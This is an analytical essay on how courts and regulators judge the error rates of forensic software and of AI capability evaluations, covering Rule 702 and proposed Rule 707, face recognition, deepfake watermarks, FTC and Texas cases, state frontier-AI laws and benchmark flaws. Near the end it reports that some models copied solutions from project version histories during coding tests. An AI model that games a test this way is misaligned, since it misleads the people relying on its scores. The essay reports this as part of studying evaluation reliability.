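*State v. Pickett* (2021) is the leading decision for the defense. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and they relied on a program called TrueAllele to link him to DNA that the state laboratory could not interpret by older methods. Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, offered to let the defense inspect the code on restrictive terms. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. He argued that validation studies were a better way to judge the program.

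A New Jersey appeals court required the company to give the defense's experts proper access, under an order protecting its secrets. The judges pointed to mistakes in other programs. In 2015, STRmix's developers acknowledged coding errors that had affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan ordered New York City's medical examiner to show the defense the code for a program the office had written. An expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without telling the user.

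Perlin had a point, because a test with known answers measures errors more directly than reading code does. An expert who reads every line still won't know how often the program includes the wrong person. But tests cover only the samples someone thought to try, so they may miss a fault that appears in rare conditions. Reading the code can show an expert which conditions to test next. Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse access, because courts can use protective orders to keep the code from a company's competitors.

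The Queensland errors raise another problem, which is that a study measures only the version of a program its researchers ran, and developers keep releasing new versions. Requiring a full validation after every small correction would discourage developers from making them. It would be more practical to run each version on the same known mixtures and publish how much the ratios change. A court could then see whether an old error rate still applies.

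### Letting the defense choose the tests

An average error rate is a poor guide to how a program performs on unusual samples, and the developer usually decides which samples to test. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), Rediet Abebe, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed letting the defense choose the samples. Its experts would search for realistic inputs, close to the facts of the case, on which the program performs badly. Computer scientists already test machine-learning systems by looking for conditions in which the systems fail.

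In Gissantaner, the defense might have tested STRmix on three-person mixtures in which one person supplied 7 percent of the DNA, varying the total amount of DNA and the number of genes the contributors shared. If STRmix had kept excluding non-contributors, the tests would have strengthened the prosecution's evidence more than any general study could.

Such a search does not produce an error rate, because someone who looks hard enough for failures will find some in any program. A jury that hears only about those failures will think the program worse than it is. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on which inputs count as close to the facts of the case, and the defense should report how many it tried. Most defendants would also need public money and a license to run the software. Even so, the proposal directly addresses Rule 702(d), which concerns the application of a method to the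 case, and courts have no comparable procedure now.

### Face recognition

Face recognition has excellent laboratory results, but its use by police has led to false arrests. In 2018, NIST reported that the best programs failed to find the right person in only 0.2 percent of searches of a database with more than 12 million people. This is a false negative rate, measured with good-quality portraits of people who were in the database. Police often have a blurred frame from a security camera and don't know whether the offender is in their database.

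A low false positive rate can also produce many false matches in a large search. Suppose a program wrongly matches one in every million pairs of different faces. A search of 10 million photographs will produce ten false matches on average, and if the offender isn't in the database, every match will be false. Some police systems return a list of the closest faces however poor the resemblance, so every search gives police someone to investigate. Error rates also vary between groups. In 2019, NIST found that many programs made 10 to 100 times as many false positives for African American and Asian faces as for white ones.

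In 2020, Detroit's police chief, James Craig, estimated that facial recognition software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers relied on it alone. That January, his department had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after searching with a poor image from a shop's camera. Craig's estimate is closer to the share of reported matches that are wrong than to a false positive rate.

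Courts have had few chances to examine the error rates of facial recognition software because prosecutors rarely offer the match itself as evidence. Police treat the match as a lead and show the suspect's photograph to a witness, whose identification then goes to the jury. The program chose the suspect because he looks like the person in the video, so even if he is innocent, a witness is more likely to misidentify him than a man picked at random. The witness's identification therefore confirms the match less strongly than it appears to.

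The defense can't make this argument without knowing how police found the suspect. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police were investigating a 2019 store robbery in West New York, New Jersey. A state search found no match, so detectives sent the video to New York City's police, whose software suggested Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of photographs. The same New Jersey appeals court that decided *Pickett* ordered prosecutors to give the defense details of the search, including the program's error rates, any editing of the image, and the other candidates. The candidate list may be the most useful of these because it shows how many other people resembled the robber about as much as Arteaga did.

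### Proposed Rule 707

An analyst who presents a STRmix result is an expert witness, so Rule 702 already applies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules was worried about results presented without an expert. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, gives the example of a face recognition witness who may have "pressed the button" without any idea how the system works. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover that witness.

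In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. Machine output would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony had a person given it. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

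By the deadline, 59 written comments had arrived. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) puts the total at more than 70 in the agenda for the next meeting, presumably because some came late.

Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", but it was unclear which instruments counted. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently (AAJ, 2026). It observed that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of an exempt instrument, does not produce machine-generated evidence at all.

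A witness at a January hearing, whose testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published, objected to borrowing the language of Rule 702. The witness wanted the committee to write standards for "machines, models and algorithms" instead of asking judges to adapt standards meant for people. The committee declined, because the same AI result would then have to meet one set of requirements when an expert presented it and another when no expert did. This was the right choice, because Rule 702 requires a reliable method, and a measured error rate shows reliability equally well for a person and a program.

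The Justice Department opposed any version of the rule. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the department, told the committee in May 2026 that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could deal with the problem under their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships between people. The AI tool's output is an opinion, and its error rate matters for the same reason an expert's does.

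### What the redraft asks of validation tests

At the same meeting the committee considered three redrafts. One would have required an expert to establish reliability, and another would have required the expert to testify at trial as well. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert but allows "other proof" in exceptional circumstances. That version also covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires notice to the other side.

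Error rates are more prominent in the draft note than in the note to Rule 702. The other proof could be convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. A judge would usually consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, and whether its training data represented the relevant population. Those questions resemble Neff's concern about the 7 percent contributor. The judge would also ask whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system and could get access to it, for example through research licenses, and whether someone could reproduce or audit the output.

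Under the note, a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain its reasoning, but the party offering the evidence may overcome this if an expert explains how the developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. The Oregon appeals court had been stricter with people in *State v. Adams*, where a low error rate did not make up for the firearms examiners' inability to state their standard. The committee's approach is more sensible because it gives priority to measured accuracy.

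The draft rule does not define "low", and a developer who runs many tests could submit only those with favorable results. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) warns that a hearing under the rule would probably require error rates, training data and validation studies that companies are reluctant to disclose.

Even with good studies, the other side would have nobody to question at trial. LCJ, a group of civil defense lawyers, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* to consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable because it came from a machine, a warning that would be more useful if it included an error rate.

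The committee invited technical experts and lawyers to discuss the redraft in Boston on October 15, 2026, but did not publish it for comment. The panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The distinction is hard to draw because the redraft's definition, taken from a 2020 statute, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people have set. A spreadsheet that forecasts a company's lost profits might qualify.

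On November 3, the legal reporter Overley (2026) wrote that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Delay is a problem because federal rulemaking is slow. The committee calculated that even a companion rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect before December 2028, and it published neither rule that summer.

Until then, judges have the existing rules and the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, whose 2025 edition includes a chapter on artificial intelligence. The manual is only advice. The judiciary's manual no longer includes its new chapter on climate science, and Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter* reports that the National Academy of Sciences will review how that chapter came about.

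### Deepfakes and watermarks

Rule 707 would cover only evidence that a party admits came from AI. The committee has drafted a separate rule, 901(c), for suspected deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI. If a party presented enough evidence of fabrication, the other side would have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Of 931 judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

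The judge's decision would often depend on software that detects fakes, and its error rate may rise as the fakes improve. At the Boston meeting, OpenAI's Shira Anderson said she did not think there would be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in the future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. Laws in California and the European Union instead require watermarks, hidden signals that an AI company adds to its system's output.

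A watermark detector has two error rates, and they matter in different cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that it finds a watermark in 60 percent of fakes, because the rest came from tools that don't add one or because someone removed it, and in 0.1 percent of genuine recordings. Finding a watermark then multiplies the odds of a fake by 600. Finding none only divides them by about 2.5:

(100% − 60%) ÷ (100% − 0.1%) = 0.40

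A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that a video is genuine, even though the detector hardly ever raises a false alarm. The false positive rate could also rise if people learned to copy a watermark onto a genuine recording to discredit it. Testing the detector only on untouched files would not reveal either problem.

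## Where could an AI capability evaluation be used as evidence?

An AI capability evaluation could become evidence in a damages suit, a criminal trial, a consumer-protection case, an enforcement action under a state AI law or a European Commission investigation. Only a trial court would apply Rule 702, or a state's version of it, in full. Elsewhere, the judge or agency can usually consider the result and then decide how much to trust it. No court seems to have admitted or excluded a capability evaluation under Rule 702 yet, but such a ruling may exist, because judges decide many Rule 702 motions without publishing an opinion. Courts and regulators have already dealt with simpler measurements of AI systems, such as how often a program recognizes AI-written text.

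### What an evaluation could help prove

In a capability evaluation, testers measure what an AI model can do by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scoring the results. Developers often compare the score with a threshold above which they have promised extra safeguards. The score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's best performance.

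A party to a dispute might use an evaluation result to argue that a model could do something harmful, that its developer knew this, or that the developer made a false statement about it. Suppose a hacker uses a model to break into a company's network, and the company sues the developer. If testers got the model to carry out the same kind of attack, it was capable of the attack under the test conditions. If they tried and failed, that is weaker evidence that the model was incapable, because other testers might have succeeded with better tools. Even a successful test doesn't show that the break-in depended on the model, since the hacker may have had other ways in.

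An evaluation's accuracy matters less when the dispute is about what the developer knew. An internal result that indicated the danger is relevant to that question even if the evaluation later turns out to be flawed. When the dispute is about a public statement, the wording matters most. If someone else later gets the model to do the task, that disproves "the model cannot do this" but not "our tests found no sign that the model can do this."

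### Civil and criminal trials

At a federal trial, the hacked company's expert would have to satisfy Rule 702. The judge would probably ask whether the testers used the same version of the model as the hacker, with similar tools and the same safeguards switched on. If not, the expert would have to justify applying the result to this attack, as in *Joiner*.

The company might avoid some of this by using the developer's own report. Hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, is usually inadmissible, but a party can't raise that objection to its own statement when the other side offers it. According to the advisory committee's note on this exception, such statements have also traditionally been free of the usual limits on opinion. A developer that has published a finding that its model can attack networks may therefore struggle to insist that its opponent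 validate the test. A developer that wants to rely on its own reassuring result can't use this exception and would usually need a witness who can defend the method.

In a criminal trial, a prosecutor might offer an evaluation to show that a defendant's AI agent could have written a piece of malware. The defendant has a constitutional right to question the witnesses against him. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution is offering an absent analyst's statements for their truth if they must be true to support an expert's opinion. Testers who prepared their report for the prosecution might therefore have to testify, which would be awkward if a large team or a foreign company ran the evaluation.

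### Testing whether a model can repeat a book

Courts have come closest to judging capability evaluations in copyright suits, where experts test how much of a protected work a model will reproduce. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. They argued in part that Llama could repeat passages from the books.

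Both sides tested whether Llama would reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model repeat its training data and could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests, using the Llama model most prone to repetition, but she also testified that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books in any meaningful way. Without holding a trial, he ruled for Meta on whether its training was lawful.

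The judge had little reason to ask for an error rate because the two experts largely agreed. The authors' expert is more persuasive on this point because her side needed long passages, which gave her every reason to look hard for them. The result covers only these books and models. Meta had also trained the models not to repeat such text, and a user who downloaded one might be able to undo some of that training.

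The authors also lost because they offered no evidence of how Llama's output would affect sales of their books. Chhabria thought their best argument was that Llama would flood the market with competing books. An evaluation of whether Llama could write a novel that readers would buy might have supplied part of the missing evidence, although the authors would also have needed to show that readers would buy it instead of their books.

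In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them. Both could be right. The examples show that the model could repeat the articles, and the number of attempts helps show how often an ordinary user would see it happen. Before a court can decide whether the test was fair, it needs to know whether the legal claim depends on what the model can do or on how often it does it.

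### Preliminary injunctions and agency hearings

A plaintiff who fears immediate harm can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. A state might seek one to stop the release of a model. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that judges usually decide such requests with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. Many judges therefore consider hearsay and treat objections to an expert's method mainly as a reason to give the testimony less weight. A judge might so accept an evaluation that nobody has had time to repeat, but the plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely, and a test of what a model can do is weak evidence of how likely anyone is to use it that way.

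Federal agencies have looser rules too. In formal hearings, section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence, but requires it to exclude what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The agency's order must rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence". A reviewing court asks whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, which is a fairly low standard.

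In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a disability case, an expert estimated how many jobs a former construction worker could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys and refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, although a refusal like hers may make an expert less credible. Evaluators often keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, or because the questions are dangerous. After *Biestek*, that secrecy would not automatically prevent an agency from relying on the result, but it would still make the error rate hard for anyone else to check.

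### Workado and the 98 percent claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can act against a company that made a performance claim without adequate evidence at the time. The FTC doesn't need to measure the product's error rate itself.

The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* concerned a program that Workado sold for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised that the program was right 98.3 percent of the time on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other systems, but it had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. Workado took the advertised figure from their results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On a mixture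 of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-generated text.

The FTC wrote that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" on AI-written marketing copy. That is misleading, because it ignores the detector's results on text that people had written. If both figures came from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have cleared 95.8 percent of the human ones:

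(53.2% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 = 74.5%

The detector would then have missed nearly half of the AI texts but wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of the human ones, so it would have been about 13 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. The FTC's press release added to the confusion by giving 53 percent as the detector's overall accuracy. The complaint also warned that a detector could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating, but it did not give the false positive rate, which is the rate that matters for that student.

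The case against Workado was still strong, because none of these figures supports the figure of 98.3 percent for marketing text. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The FTC's standard therefore includes general acceptance, the old *Frye* test.

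Workado must also keep the records an outsider would need to check an error rate. These include the test protocol and data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use, and any tables of right and wrong answers. This is a sensible list for any AI evaluation, but people outside the FTC may never see the records. The agency declined two advocacy groups' requests to require independent testing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a further duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on Workado's website. The final order contains no such provision, though one of its definitions still refers to it.

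The FTC's order binds only Workado. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), observed that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. A developer that advertised its model as unable to help build a weapon would also be making a performance claim, and the FTC could ask what tests supported it.

### Pieces Technologies and the missing denominator

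States have their own consumer-protection laws, and Texas used one against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' medical records. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the software generates. The state called that rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

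The claim means little unless we know what the company counted. If it counted individual statements, and a typical summary contained 50 of them, one severe error per 100,000 statements would be one in every 2,000 summaries. "Severe" also needs a definition, because a company can lower its reported rate by calling fewer errors severe. Even if checkers found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 independent outputs carefully to show that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, but only those that someone checked are evidence of the error rate.

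The 2024 settlement dealt with the first two problems. Pieces agreed to disclose what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor support its claims. The agreement included no civil penalty, according to National Law Review. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement did not require anyone to establish the true rate, so it left open who was right.

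### State laws on frontier AI

Three states now require the largest AI developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework that sets out their capability thresholds, follow that framework, and summarize the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

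A disputed evaluation would matter most under the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer reports that its model is below its threshold for helping to make a biological weapon, and outside testers later get a much higher score. California would have to show that the developer's statement was false, and could offer the outside evaluation as evidence. The developer could defend itself under the law by arguing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. Its own evaluation would be evidence of what it had reason to believe. If its staff had warned that the test often missed real capabilities, a confident statement would look less reasonable.

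The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. To address this exclusion, testers would have to find out what someone could learn about a pathogen from textbooks and websites, as well as count the model's correct answers.

The good-faith defense covers statements but not a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promised to run an evaluation and skipped it could owe a penalty even if its model was harmless. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general may sue.

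New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can sue a large developer for a false statement or a missed report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Private citizens can't sue under the act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. If those rules cover how developers test their models, a court could compare an evaluation with a written standard.

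Illinois goes further. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the state's act also takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to pay for an annual independent third-party audit from January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this the first such requirement in the United States. The audit concerns compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without learning how often those tests give the wrong answer. NIST's reviewers likewise distinguished between whether firearms examiners follow a procedure and how well that procedure performs.

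These lawsuits would normally be heard in state court, and all three states still use versions of the *Frye* test, which requires general acceptance in the relevant field. Many people who design these evaluations work for the developers or for organizations that test models with the developers' permission, so a judge would have to decide whether evaluation designers alone count as that field.

### The European Commission and the EU courts

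The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

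The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing it access to a model. An evaluation could help a provider, too. If its model used enough computing power to fall under the strictest rules, the provider may argue that the model lacks the capabilities those rules are meant for.

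A provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which have no equivalent of Rule 702. Judges may consider almost any relevant evidence and then decide how reliable it is. They give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) they have checked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion. In *Intel v Commission*, for example, the General Court examined the Commission's economic test customer by customer, found errors in it, and annulled a €1.06 billion fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

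*Dyson v Commission* (2018) is closer to a dispute about test conditions. The Commission had based energy labels for vacuum cleaners on tests with an empty dust container, arguing that tests with a full one were not reliably reproducible. The General Court annulled the labeling rules because the underlying law required information about energy consumption during use, and people use vacuum cleaners with dust in them. A provider could make a similar argument if the Commission used an evaluation of a model with all its safeguards removed to show what ordinary users could do. The argument would be weaker if the Commission was worried that someone might steal the model and remove the safeguards.

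National courts in Europe also weigh such evidence without a separate admissibility hearing. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music-rights society, after simple prompts led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. The judges inferred that the model had memorized the lyrics because they were too long and complex to match by coincidence. This reasoning works without an error rate because a false positive was so unlikely. It would not help a court decide whether a model that failed a test could have passed it.

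Afroze (2026), in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, compares the European and American systems for forensic AI, such as face recognition. The EU act requires companies to document and test these products before selling them, while an American judge examines a product only after a party to a case objects to it. Afroze prefers the European approach and proposes that courts presume evidence inadmissible if the technical documentation is missing. This would give companies a strong reason to keep records. But complete documentation can still describe a poor test, so a judge would also have to look at the measured error rate.

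## What is the error rate of an AI capability evaluation?

Nobody seems to have measured the error rate of an AI capability evaluation. Testers can estimate how precise a model's score is, but the *Daubert* factor concerns how often a method gives the wrong answer. A capability evaluation is usually meant to show whether a model is above or below a danger threshold. A false positive puts a model without the dangerous ability above the threshold, and a false negative puts a model with the ability below it.

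In measuring an evaluation's error rate, each model counts as one trial, however many questions it answers. A fingerprint examiner may compare fifty features in a pair of prints, but she reaches one conclusion, which is right or wrong. Similarly, testers who put 5,000 questions to one model learn a lot about its score but classify it only once. To show with 95 percent confidence that an evaluation misses fewer than 5 percent of dangerous models, they would have to try it on 59 models that are truly above the danger threshold and miss none.

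### How precise is a score?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

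By the exact binomial method, 3 completions in 10 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent for the model's success rate. The width of this interval may not matter if the question is whether the model can complete this attack at all, because one genuine completion shows that it can. Even at a 7 percent success rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

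Failures are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, completed none of its 10 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative. AISI's chart shows each model's best and worst attempts instead of a confidence interval. The range between best and worst tends to widen with more attempts, while a confidence interval narrows.

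Longer tests look more precise than they are when the answers come in groups. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of 1,000 answers right. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) = 1.4 percentage points

The 95 percent interval is then about 3 points either side of the score. But if the testers asked 100 questions ten times each, and the model always repeated its first answer, they have only 100 independent answers. The standard error is then 4.6 points, and the interval is 9 points either side. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, the corrected standard error can be more than three times the uncorrected one.

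The usual formula for standard error is also unreliable for small samples. Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the model can never succeed. Testers with few attempts should therefore use an exact method.

Chance can affect which problems a model solves even when its score stays the same. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI's FrontierMath set. The model solved 6 problems in each run, but only 4 of them were the same. The runs used different software, which may explain part of the difference.

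Official guidance has begun to address these problems. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, used statistical models to separate the sources of variation in a score, including how hard each question is, and illustrated the approach with 22 models and three common tests. They distinguish accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as Future Ethics explains in a summary. A court would normally care about the wider population. NIST also sought comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests, and acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, does not cover how to interpret results.

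Better statistics will give a more accurate picture of how uncertain a score is, but they alone can't show that a model is on the right side of a threshold. Showing that also requires a test that measures the right ability and marks the answers correctly.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a test. If the answer key is wrong, a model may score below 50 percent even though it gave the right answers.

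This has happened to widely used tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and automated checks determine whether the model's code works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. One check required the code to contain a function called "get_annotation", although that name did not appear in the instructions.

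OpenAI chose the problems that were hardest for its model, so the 59.4 percent fault rate does not apply to the whole test. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of the full set, which means a flawless programmer would score roughly 84 percent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, so close to that limit that the test could no longer distinguish a very good model from a perfect one.

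OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the benchmark's 731 tasks. One, by AI agents and a researcher, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent), and the other, by software engineers, judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). Both looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed some broken ones. An outside audit of every task, which a forum user describes in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent unsolvable. This category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks whose checks were too lenient.

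Lenient checks cause the opposite error by passing incomplete work. The best model passed 587 tasks, or 80.3 percent. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the tasks it passed were broken. The checks on those tasks may have been lenient, or the model may have happened to meet an unstated requirement or seen the answer in training.

Reviewers found more errors in FrontierMath's answer key the more closely they examined it. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that an early review suggested about one problem in 20 needed correction. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The final figure was 42 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

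Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. A stable ranking reassures someone choosing between models, but whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its score. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35 percent to 72.5 percent, which would put it above the hypothetical 50 percent threshold without any change in the model.

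The corrections probably don't account for quite all of that rise. A score of 35 percent is 17 of the 48 problems Epoch used. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 7 problems Epoch removed and had been right about all 12 that Epoch corrected, its new score would be 29 of 41, or 71 percent. The remaining difference is small enough to come from chance or different settings.

### Answers the model has seen

A model may also score well because the test questions were in its training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified. Each could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible from the instructions alone. The test therefore understated models' ability on some problems and overstated it on others, and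 nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

Some models look up the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a competing model, ran a stricter test and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes. When Cursor blocked the sources, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Copying an answer doesn't prove that a model couldn't have solved the problem. If those figures are right, the copied answers made up about 55 points of the score, but the model lost only 14 without them, so it could have solved most of those problems by itself.

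Testers can check for an unfair advantage by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of its problems, but Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the held-back problems. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 percent and 55 percent, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the easier tiers had only 53 held-back problems, so a rough 95 percent interval for the advantage there runs from −5 to +25 percentage points, and the check could have missed a large advantage.

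PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on data they can't have seen. It will begin with models that interpret images. Secret questions should reduce false positives from memorization, but they also make the answer key harder for outsiders to check.

### The harness can change the result

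A score measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies its tools and memory during the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games that come without instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently a player works out the rules and wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

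| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
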